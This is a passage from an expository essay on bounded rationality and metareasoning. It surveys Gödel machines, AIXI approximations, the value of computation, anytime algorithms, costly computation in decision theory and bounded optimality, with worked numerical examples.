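where u is the utility function. Time t₁ has to be slightly in the future, because checking the proof also takes time. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes sure that t₁ has not already passed, and then it switches.

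Schmidhuber proves that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, making such a switch is better than waiting for a rewrite it might find later. Keeping the current code includes continuing to look for other rewrites, so a proof that switching is better than keeping the code also shows that switching is better than waiting.

One of the simplest rewrites on Schmidhuber's list changes how the Gödel machine divides its time between searching for proofs and interacting with the environment. Hutter's algorithm cannot change its own 10/10/80 split. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may quickly be able to prove that leaving now and working out the details later is better than following its current plans. The Gödel machine comes closest in this family to managing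 its own time, because it keeps a clock, compares two uses of the time that remains, and changes its program accordingly.

But it can only do this once it has a proof. Until then, it follows the initial program. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search. It runs all possible proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a proof-writing program of 100 instructions gets about one step in 10^100, so the hungry agent could easily still be searching for a proof when the supermarket closes.

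Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

### Approximations of AIXI

Other researchers have made AIXI computable by changing its weights or replacing its exact sums with estimates. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an agent that uses Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that are quick to compute. This agent can predict its expected reward to any desired accuracy in finite time. The paper also describes a working program by Joel Veness and colleagues, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them and considers only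 a restricted class of environments. It learned to play several simple games reasonably well, including tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man. The sampling can stop at any point, but the person running the program decides how much to allow before each move.

Most of the recent work extends the ideal agent rather than reducing the computation it needs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function. An optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future barely affect its value. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) starts from a version of AIXI that discounts later rewards and reformulates it for quantum information.

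*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* recommends "reflective AIXI", a version of AIXI that can reason about environments containing agents like itself. Reflective AIXI has a randomised anytime algorithm, which is a better computability result than anyone has shown for ordinary AIXI, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) concedes that existing approximations of AIXI are impractical, but says they suggest that intelligence can be measured on a continuous scale with AIXI as the upper bound. On this view, programs that people can run belong on the same scale, and given the right algorithms, their scores rise with more computing power and data.

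### The case for having a target

Defenders of AIXI usually say that nobody needs to run it. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a programmer who complains that a theorist's model needs too much computation to run. The theorist replies that it is meant to help people understand something that also matters for the programs they do run. Hutter argues that he has reduced the problem of artificial intelligence to purely computational questions, and that a formal theory is often a great step forward even if nobody can compute it. He cites the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models. Researchers obtained this method by scaling down Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction.

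Defenders also argue that approximations cannot be compared without an ideal to approximate. Ranking two agents only requires a way of scoring them, but the ideal agent's score also shows how much room for improvement is left. In the lever example, an agent that always pulls left would earn 10 on average over ten cycles, which is 3.2 less than the best policy's average of 13.2.

Shane Legg and Hutter defined such a score in 2007. It is the sum of an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

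AIXI is also a less definite target than it appears, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the 10-bit program took 12 bits and the 12-bit program took 10, AIXI would start out believing that the right lever probably gives a reward of 3. Enough data corrects a poor starting point when an agent only makes predictions, but an agent that acts may never collect that data. If the language gives enough weight to the hypothesis that touching the right lever ends all rewards forever, AIXI will never touch the lever and so will never learn whether the hypothesis is true.

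*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some choices of weights prevent AIXI from converging to the best behaviour, contrary to what researchers had conjectured. As a remedy, it mentions making the agent explore more, for instance by having it pick a hypothesis at random according to the weights and act on it for a while. But no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter himself describes two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent is rewarded forever or never, and the right action in one is wrong in the other.

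Demski and Garrabrant generally agree that the ideal agent should be defined first and limited afterwards, but they make an exception for AIXI because it has to be much bigger than the world it learns about. They argue that an agent that is part of its world faces different kinds of problems from the one AIXI solves, so an approximation of AIXI that needs less computation would not solve them either.

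The ideal agent is least helpful as a target for managing time. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time and memory out of their intelligence score, a choice that Wang disputes. Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents that would choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs so much computation that it would never act in practice.

To compare agents that people can run, Schaul and colleagues had to change the scoring. They give each agent a fixed amount of time to divide between an unscored learning phase and a scored evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch to evaluation, and it cannot switch back. If it switches too early, it plays badly, and if it never switches, it scores zero. Their test thus measures one decision about how to use time, but AIXI cannot take part because no computer can run it.

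## The view that computation is a cost to be weighed like any other

AIXI's definition leaves out the time it takes to choose an action. The most direct fix is to keep the expected-utility formula and count deliberation among the things that lower utility. An hour of planning then lowers utility just as using fuel or money does, and the agent should spend that hour only if it expects a better choice to make up for the loss.

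The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1952, writing that once the cost of computing counts, "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in Halpern and Pass, 2011, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*). Good defined type I rationality as maximising expected utility regardless of the effort involved, and type II rationality as maximising it with the cost of deliberation included. A type II chess player with 30 seconds left can rationally play a move that an hour's analysis would reject. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) cites a 1971 paper for the distinction, while *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces it to 1952.

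### The value of one computation

In the earlier example, the agent with the full disk would lose 2 by deleting a map and had a 5% chance of losing 100 by deleting photographs. Suppose it can first analyse its log of which files the owner opens, which would settle whether the owner will ever want the photographs. There is a 95% chance that the agent finds they won't be wanted and deletes them at no loss. Otherwise it deletes the map, as it would have done without the analysis. Its expected utility rises from −2 to −0.1, so the analysis is worth doing if doing it lowers utility by less than 1.9.

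Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this reasoning into a general theory in the late 1980s. In the simplest case, where the agent acts as soon as the computation ends, the value of a computation S is

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(S)

where α is the action that looks best now, α_S is the action that will look best after S, and TC(S) is the cost of the time S takes. If S cannot change the agent's choice, α_S is the same as α and the first term is zero. A computation can therefore make the agent much better informed and still be a waste of time.

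Metareasoning is reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop and act. Russell and Wefald's ideal procedure for it is to keep doing the computation with the highest expected value until none has a positive expected value, and then take the action that looks best.

Schut and Wooldridge explain that an agent can subtract a single time cost only if delay lowers the value of every action equally, so that the best action stays the best while the agent thinks. Schmidhuber's hungry agent doesn't meet this condition if it can order a pizza as well as go to the supermarket, because half an hour of planning would rule out the supermarket but not the pizza. In such cases the agent has to work out the effect of the delay on each action separately.

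### An example that needs two steps

The formula above treats S as the last computation before the agent acts, so it badly undervalues computations that are useful only in combination.

Suppose action A is worth 14 for certain. Action B is worth the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 9. Finding out one part reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3. At the start, B is worth 9 on average, so the agent prefers A.

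If the agent looks at one part and finds a 9, B is worth 9 plus an average of 4.5, or 13.5, which is still less than A's 14. If it finds a 0, B is worth only 4.5. A single look can never change the choice, so its value by the formula is −0.3, and an agent that evaluates one step at a time takes A immediately.

But there is a one in four chance that both parts are 9, in which case B is worth 18, or 4 more than A. Finding out whether they are gains the agent 1 on average, before the cost of looking. The best plan is to look at the first part, and at the second only if the first is 9, because after a 0 B can be worth at most 9. The agent always takes the first look and takes the second half the time, for an expected cost of 0.45. The plan earns 14.55 on average, which is 0.55 more than taking A at once.

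Russell and Wefald knew about this problem, and their general definition adds up the utilities of all the ways the agent might go on computing after S, weighted by their probabilities. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the idea more compactly, defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. In the example, the first look has a value of 0.55 by this definition, but −0.3 if the agent has to act immediately afterwards.

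### Metalevel decision processes

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, made the general definition precise by treating the choice of computations as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of a series of choices, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. In their metalevel version, the model has these parts:

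- A state is the list of results the agent has computed so far, which determines what it believes.
- An action is either another computation or stopping.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost.
- Stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the action that then looks best.

The value of a policy π, meaning a rule for what to compute in each state, is then

V(π) = E[−c·N + max_i μ_i]

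where N is the number of computations the agent does before stopping, and μ_i is the expected utility of action i given all the results. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), the same kind of policy serves as a mathematical description of a strategy that a person might use for making a decision.

Working backwards from the last possible computation solves small problems of this kind. For the two-part example, the values from each state onwards are as follows.

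| What the agent knows about B | Stop now | One look, then act | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 13.7 | 14.55 |
| One part is 0 | 14 | 13.7 | 14 |
| One part is 9 | 14 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Both parts are 9 | 18 | – | 18 |

The one-step rule gives the right answer in the second and third rows. It fails only at the start, because the benefit of the first look comes from the chance of reaching the third row, where another look is worth 1.7.

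Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best plan would stop, but it may stop too early. The agent can safely stop only if the rule would also stop in every state the agent could still reach. In the example, the state with one 9 fails this test.

### Why planning the whole sequence is hard

The two-part example has nine states, since each part can be unknown, 0 or 9. If B had 20 parts of different sizes, there would be 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion. The calculation would cost the agent far more than the few looks it saves, at 0.3 each, but the example so far leaves out the cost of calculation.

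The sequence may also have no maximum length. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first action succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent initially considers these rates equally likely. It can test the second action by simulation. After equal numbers of successes and failures, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth doing, the next one is too, however much the agent has already spent. An agent that follows the best plan can therefore spend more on simulations than the decision was worth, though with probability 1 it eventually stops.

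On average, an agent following the best plan cannot overspend in this way, because its expected number of computations is at most the value of learning everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the two-part example, this limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 computations, and the best plan uses 1.5 on average.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent can also go wrong by scoring each action separately for how much it deserves attention and always investigating the one with the highest score. Suppose the first action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and learning the value of either costs 0.2. With only these two actions, the agent should investigate the first one first, which gives 1.05 on average against 1.01 for the other order. If there is also a third action known to be worth 1, the agent should start with the second action instead, which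 gives 1.20 against 1.14, even though nothing about the first two actions has changed.

For some simpler problems, Hay and colleagues can bound the number of simulations in the best plan. If one of two actions has a known success rate, the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, then the best plan never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 247 when c = 0.001. Working out the plan takes time of order 1/c², however, so a tenfold reduction in c can make this take up to about a hundred times longer.

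They also propose a compromise, the "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one action at a time. It solves the two-part example because both looks concern B. In tests with 25 actions and a wide range of simulation costs, it did significantly better than every other rule they tried. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so lowering the cost of simulations stopped improving its results.

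### Tests in Othello and Go

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald admit that valuing each computation as if it were the last is untenable in general, but they use the assumption in a program that plays Othello. The program estimates the value of examining each position and starts with the highest. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula for judging positions, so the advantage came from choosing which ones to examine.

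Hay and colleagues tested a related method on the game of Go. Many Go programs of the time chose moves by playing out thousands of random games from the current position. They decided which move to try next with the UCT algorithm, which comes from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines and loses money on every bad one. Simulating a terrible move, however, takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT spends too little effort on moves that look poor so far but might turn out best. Bandit theory also has no rule for when to stop, since it assumes that the gambler goes on forever.

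The researchers modified Pachi, a strong Go program. For its next move, their version chose simulations by an upper bound on how much each could improve the choice. It stopped when this bound fell below a fixed cost, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. They played it against Pachi's ordinary UCT version on a 9 × 9 board for 1,000 games at each setting. With a cost of 10^−6 per simulation and a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of the games.

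That is far more than luck could explain over a thousand games. But the researchers found the best cost by trying several in the same kind of match, so the 64% may be slightly too high. UCT was also not Pachi's strongest engine. The researchers avoided the stronger engines because the extra features in those engines would have obscured the effect they were studying.

The advantage was largest for moderate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, saving some for later helped little. We would expect this if much of the benefit comes from moving effort between decisions.

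### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Choosing every computation separately takes effort, and many agents can instead just decide how long to run a given algorithm. Anytime algorithms suit this approach because they can stop at any moment with an answer. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed them for planning in the late 1980s. To let an agent decide when to stop, they added a performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. The designer obtains it by running the algorithm on many earlier problems.

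Dean and Boddy's example was a robot courier that has to deliver packages to several places. One anytime algorithm for planning the route starts with any tour, tries random changes, and keeps those that make the tour shorter. Suppose that after t minutes of computing, the tour is expected to take 60 + 40 · 2^(−t) minutes, and that the robot stands still while it computes. The expected total time is then t + 60 + 40 · 2^(−t) minutes.

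| Minutes of computing | Expected tour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | 70 | 72 |
| 3 | 65 | 68 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 61.25 | 66.25 |
| 6 | 60.63 | 66.63 |

The fifth minute of computing shortens the tour by 1.25 minutes, more than the minute it takes. The sixth shortens it by only about 0.63, so the robot should leave after five. In general, an agent should stop computing when the marginal gain, the improvement from a little more computing, no longer exceeds the marginal cost. If Q(t) is the expected quality of the answer and C(t) is the cost of the time, both in units of utility, the agent stops when Q′(t) = C′(t). For the robot, this is after about 4.8 minutes.

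Under this rule, the agent considers only the next step, which works here because each minute adds less than the one before. Dean and Boddy's method requires this condition: the slope of a performance profile must never increase. The two-part example violates it, because the expected utility before costs is 14 after no looks, 14 after one and 15 after two. An agent that compared marginal gain with marginal cost would stop before the first look, since that look alone adds nothing.

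Profiles also allow an agent to divide its time between problems. Suppose it must respond to one event in three minutes and to another in five. Successive minutes of thinking about the first event improve the response by 8, 4 and 2, and for the second event by 6, 5, 3 and 1. Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure works backwards from the last event:

1. The last two minutes go to the second event, since the first will already have happened. They bring 6 and 5.
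2. Each of the three earlier minutes goes to whichever event offers the larger next gain. These gains are 8 and 4 for the first event, then 3 for the second.
3. The agent puts the minutes in order, thinking about the first event for two minutes and then about the second for three.

The total gain is 26, compared with 25 if the first three minutes were spent entirely on the first event. Schut and Wooldridge report a proof that the procedure always finds the best division if the profiles have the required shape and the value of each response doesn't depend on the others. Dean and Boddy also have a version for events whose timing is uncertain.

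The scheduler manages its time, but it depends on the profiles, and a profile based on past problems gives only an average. If the courier's packages today are unusually hard to route, the robot may stop when it could still improve the route a lot.

### A patient who cannot wait

Horvitz and colleagues applied the same principle to medical decisions. They define the expected value of computation as the expected gain in the utility of the outcome minus the extra cost of the reasoning. In their main example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator, which could save her life if she is in respiratory failure but carries serious risks if she is not.

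The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts. Exact calculation can take far too long, so the program uses methods that narrow the answer gradually. While it runs, it has a rough estimate of the probability it would reach if it had time to finish.

Suppose using a ventilator unnecessarily loses 20 units of utility, and failing to treat respiratory failure loses 80. Treatment is then the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above 20%. The program hasn't finished calculating that probability, and it assigns equal chances to a final answer of 5% or 25%. If it has to decide now, it should use the average, 15%, and recommend no treatment, for an expected loss of 12. If it could finish instantly, it would recommend no treatment at 5%, with an expected loss of 4, and treatment at 25%, with an expected loss of 15. These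 average 9.5, so finishing the calculation is worth 2.5 units before counting the delay.

If the possible answers were 10% and 18% instead, finishing would be worth nothing. Both are below 20%, so the program would have a more accurate probability but make the same recommendation.

In this example, waiting harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, so the harm from delay is not a fixed amount per minute. As time passes, treatment does less good for a patient who needed it at the start, so the 20% threshold shifts while the program is still working.

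### Choosing a Turing machine and paying for it

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass bring Turing machines back in. In their model, the agent doesn't choose an action, or one computation at a time. It chooses a whole Turing machine, which then computes the action, and the agent pays for what that machine uses. The expected utility of choosing machine M is

EU(M) = Σ P(x) · u(x, M(x), C(M, x))

where x runs over the possible situations, including the input, M(x) is the machine's output, and C(M, x) is its complexity. Halpern and Pass let this complexity stand for running time, memory, the number of states in the machine, or even the difficulty of thinking of the machine in the first place.

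The model avoids the one-step error because each machine is a complete plan. In the two-part example, one of the available machines looks at the first part, and looks at the second only if the first is 9. The model also counts memory use against a machine, while most work on the value of computation considers time but not memory.

The standard example for this view is a bet about prime numbers. In the version in *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), an agent is given a random odd number of n binary digits and must say whether it is prime. The agent wins $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and receives $1 for giving up. In traditional game theory computation is free, so the agent should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation is charged for, testing the number is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1. Guessing is better than giving up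 only if the guess has more than a 99.9% chance of being right.

About 2.9% of the candidates with 100 binary digits are prime. A machine that always answers "not prime" would lose about $27 on average, so someone without a computer should give up. Halpern and Pass expect most people to do so as the numbers get longer. But primes become rarer among larger numbers, and beyond about 2,900 binary digits, always answering "not prime" is right more than 99.9% of the time. The best machine for an agent that finds computing expensive then gives that answer without doing any arithmetic, rather than giving up.

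A technical difficulty arises if the agent chooses its machine after seeing the number it has to test. For any particular number, the best machine is a trivial one that just prints "prime" or "not prime", so an agent that knew which was right would not have to compute the answer. Halpern and Pass deal with this by having the agent choose before it sees the number, or by letting it be unsure about mathematical facts. In the second case, it can give some probability to a prime number not being prime, which is impossible but which a limited agent might well believe.

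The same approach puts a dollar value on information that only saves work. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, the combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time for 2^20 attempts, or about a million. Its chance of opening the safe is one in 2^20, so its expected gain is about 95 cents. If someone tells it the first 20 digits, it can try all the remaining combinations and is certain to succeed. Standard decision theory gives those digits no value, because they don't change the probabilities of the possible secrets.

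### Apparently irrational choices

Halpern and Pass use the cost of computation to explain behaviour that would look irrational if thinking were free, such as people's tendency to give too much weight to the first evidence they hear. Suppose someone has to decide which of two equally likely answers is correct, and each report supports the correct one with probability 2/3. A right decision is worth 1 and reading a report costs 0.04. Working backwards shows that the best plan is to read until one answer is ahead by two reports and then ignore the rest.

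Two people who follow this plan can be offered the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. For example, one has already heard a report that a defendant is innocent, and the other a report that he is guilty. Three new reports then arrive, in the order innocent, guilty, guilty. The first person stops after one new report, with innocence ahead by two. The second reads all three and stops with guilt ahead by two. Both have followed the best plan, and both think they have an 80% chance of being right.

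In another example, Harvard offered its professors new health insurance plans, and older professors who already had a plan were much less likely to choose a new one than new professors were. Halpern and Pass explain this by the cost of comparing plans, since someone who is reasonably happy with their present plan may decide that the comparison isn't worth the effort.

Players can end up cooperating when using memory lowers their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5. People often cooperate when they repeat the game for a known number of rounds, although standard theory predicts that they will always defect. Defecting is best in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before,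 and so on back to the start.

"Tit for tat" is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which raises the payoff by 2. But this requires counting the rounds, while tit for tat needs no memory if the game shows each player the other's last move. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before and there are 50 rounds, the gain from the final defection is about 0.01. If the memory needed to count rounds lowers a player's payoff by more than that, the player does worse by planning to defect, so two players who both use tit for tat have no reason to change.

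A theory like this can explain too much. Halpern and Pass admit that any computable strategy becomes the best one if the theorist makes the alternatives expensive enough. They reply that people really do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. That is true, but it doesn't tell a theorist how large the charge should be in a given case. (In another line of research, which Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, review, theorists set no charge and instead limit the agent to a machine with a fixed number of states.)

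Their proposed test of the memory explanation is more convincing, because it varies the effort of keeping count instead of assuming it. An experimenter could run the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a counter showing how many rounds remain. If players who can see the counter defect more often near the end, the effort of keeping count was probably part of the reason players without one cooperated.

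## The view that what should be optimal is the program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, aim to find the program that does best on a given machine. In their model the world keeps changing while the machine computes, so a slow program loses utility only if its delay matters in the world. They therefore need no separate penalty for computation, whereas Halpern and Pass leave the theorist to decide how large that penalty should be.

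### Four notions of rationality

Russell and his co-author, the computer scientist Devika Subramanian, compare four properties to find which one AI researchers should try to give their systems.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed. Choosing an action takes time, so no physical machine can meet this standard except in trivial environments.

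A calculatively rational agent eventually produces the choice that would have been right when it began to think. The paper's example is a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian thought most AI research had aimed for this property, following McCarthy's advice to put capability in principle before capability in practice. They suspected, without proof, that such designs are poor starting points for programs that must work in real time. If they were right, scaling down AIXI is a poor way to get a practical agent.

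Metalevel rationality is one reading of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent carries out the best combination of computations and action. But working out which combination is best can take longer than the agent has to decide.

Under bounded optimality, an agent's program is optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments the agent faces.

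The difference comes from looking at more than one decision. For any single decision, there is always a best sequence of computations, and it is hard to see what could justify running a worse one. But a program must make many decisions, and a quick rule that is usually about right in choosing computations can do better than a perfect rule that uses up the available time.

### Agent, machine and program

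The formal definition has four ingredients:

- The environment E has a state at each moment. The current state determines what the agent observes, and the state and the agent's action together determine the next state.
- An agent function f is a policy that covers every time step, including those when the agent does nothing because it is still thinking.
- The architecture M is the machine. In each time step it takes a program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action.
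- The program l is anything written in M's language, L_M. Running l on M produces one particular agent function.

Utility here measures the whole history of the environment. The designer sets it, and the program need not contain any representation of it. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility that results from running l on M, where **E** is the set of environments the designer expects, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

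l_opt = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Perfect rationality uses the same average but takes the maximum over all agent functions:

f_opt = arg max V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f

Most agent functions do not correspond to any program on M. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would eventually find the best move in each position, but its agent function on a real computer is to do nothing for an extremely long time and lose on time. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on M if some program on M produces each action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program that produces the output eventually.

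An optimal program always exists because the maximum covers only programs that M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. He also argues that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. In his view, the question of what to do when one cannot work out what to do has no answer, but one can ask which configuration would do best on average.

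### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a machine that sorts mail. A camera scans the zip code on each letter, a computer tries to read it, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the current one has gone to a bin, the machine jams. The computer can always avoid a jam by sending the letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time.

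The computer can use several decision procedures to read the code, in this case neural networks of different sizes. Network i takes time t_i and has quality q_i, the probability that it reads the code correctly. Larger networks are slower and more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run one after another. When the machine has to act, it uses the answer from the best network that has finished.

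If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second of running time lowers the score by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single network with the highest q_i − c · t_i. Running several networks is worthwhile only when the deadline is uncertain, such as when letters arrive at irregular intervals and the machine detects each one just in time to act.

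In a variation on a small example from the paper, a quick network takes 1 second and is right 20% of the time, a medium one takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Chance of a correct reading |
|---|---|
| Quick | 18% |
| Medium | 25% |
| Slow | 21% |
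| Quick, then slow | 28% |
| Quick, then medium | 30% |

In the last row, the machine has only the quick answer between 1 and 6 seconds and the medium answer after that. The next letter has a 50% chance of arriving in the first period and a 40% chance in the second, so the result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30.

With more networks, there are too many lists to try one by one. Russell and Subramanian first prove that some best list runs its networks in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that still leaves 2^40 lists, or about a trillion. Their algorithm therefore fills in a table, where S(i, t) is the highest value of any list that ends with network i finishing at time t:

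S(i, t) = max_k [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) · (1 − P(t))]

Here k runs over the less accurate networks, plus the option of having run none, and P(t) is the probability that the deadline has come by time t. The second term is the improvement in quality times the chance that there is still time to use it. In the example, the quick network contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the medium one adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.30, as before. The computation takes on the order of n²L steps for n networks with total running time L. For 40 networks that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps.

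The researchers simulated a sorter with 40 such networks. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after 1 second and 93% after 3. They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that will finish in time for 50% or 90% of letters.

Both the best sequence and the best single network achieved the most utility per second at about 6 letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better, with no extra hardware. The 90% rule did badly when letters came every 3 seconds or faster, and the 50% rule fell far behind once the average gap exceeded 5 seconds. In a separate test with an average gap of 20 seconds, the sequence's lead over the single network grew as the gaps became more irregular. This is to be expected, because a machine that already has a rough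 answer loses less when a letter comes early. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter could gain more or less.

### As good as any rival on a faster machine

For larger problems, finding the exact best program is usually hopeless, and a small change to the machine could make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore borrow complexity theory's habit of ignoring constant factors. They call a program l asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program l′ and every sufficiently large n,

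V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. (A version for memory gives the machine k times more memory.) In other words, the program may be slower than its rivals, but a faster machine would make up for it.

The definition makes the machine k times faster rather than giving the program k times longer, because the two are not equivalent when programs control their own running time and the letters keep arriving. They are equivalent in an ordinary computing problem, where only the right answer and the running time count. In that case, the algorithms that satisfy the definition are exactly those that are optimal up to a constant factor.

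That equivalence creates some familiar difficulties. Blum's theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For those problems, no program is asymptotically bounded-optimal, even though every finite machine has a bounded-optimal program. When answers are easy to check and some efficient program is asymptotically bounded-optimal, Levin search generally is too, though its constant could be 2^100. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets their definition "unless k were enormous", but the definition sets no maximum for this constant.

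### Doubling the time limit

A program that suits one deadline may be useless for another. A universal program, in Russell and Subramanian's sense, is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a whole family of deadlines and time costs. To construct one, they use a schedule that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on, starting each from the beginning and keeping the best answer so far.

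The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because all the time spent on that run is then wasted.

| Longest finished run | It finishes at | The next run finishes at | Longest finished run as a share of the time elapsed just before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2/7, or 29% |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 4/15, or 27% |
| 8 | 15 | 31 | 8/31, or 26% |

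The share keeps falling but stays above a quarter. So if an interruption comes at any time t after the first run ends, a run longer than t/4 has already finished.

Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run approaches r²/(r − 1). This is 4 for r = 2, and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. With a smaller r the machine spends too much time on short runs, and with a larger r it can lose too much work in an unfinished run. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), no schedule of any kind has a ratio below 4, and under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it.

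A machine four times faster makes up for the loss. By time t it has done the work of 4t units on the original machine, so it has finished a run with a limit of more than t. Its answer is therefore at least as good as one from a program designed for a deadline at exactly t.

In the mail example, no network finishes within half a second. The quick network is the best choice for time limits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one for a limit of 8, so the universal program runs the quick network three times and then the slow one. On a computer four times as fast, it has the quick network's answer after 0.25 seconds and the slow network's after 2.5 seconds. The best sequence on the original computer has the quick network's answer after 1 second and the medium network's after 6, so the universal program is never behind. It wastes two runs of the quick network, but the faster computer makes up for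 the lost time. In the full simulation, the universal program on the faster machine also had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence on the original machine, at every arrival rate the researchers tried.

The schedule makes an anytime algorithm out of programs that may give nothing useful until they finish, but it doesn't determine when to stop. If the program receives a signal that a deadline is approaching, it can stop then. If instead each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the designer has to specify the quality at which the program should stop.

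A prediction of the interruption time can also improve the schedule, as *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes. If an interruption is likely after 20 seconds, the schedule can use the first 10 seconds for shorter runs and the next 10 for a single run that finishes at the 20-second mark. The loss factor falls from 4 to 2 if the prediction is right, and is still no more than 4 if it is wrong. But if the interruption comes slightly early, the 10-second run is unfinished and the longest finished run lasted only 5 seconds, so nearly all the benefit disappears. When the prediction is a probability distribution over possible times, a schedule can guarantee a factor of about 2.77 on average. The paper also shows that, in one difficult case, performance degrades gradually as the errors in this distribution grow.

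### Finding the best program

Knowing that one of 2^(2^26) chess programs is the best does not help anyone write it, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one it is. The definition sets a target but, for most machines and environments, gives no method for reaching it.

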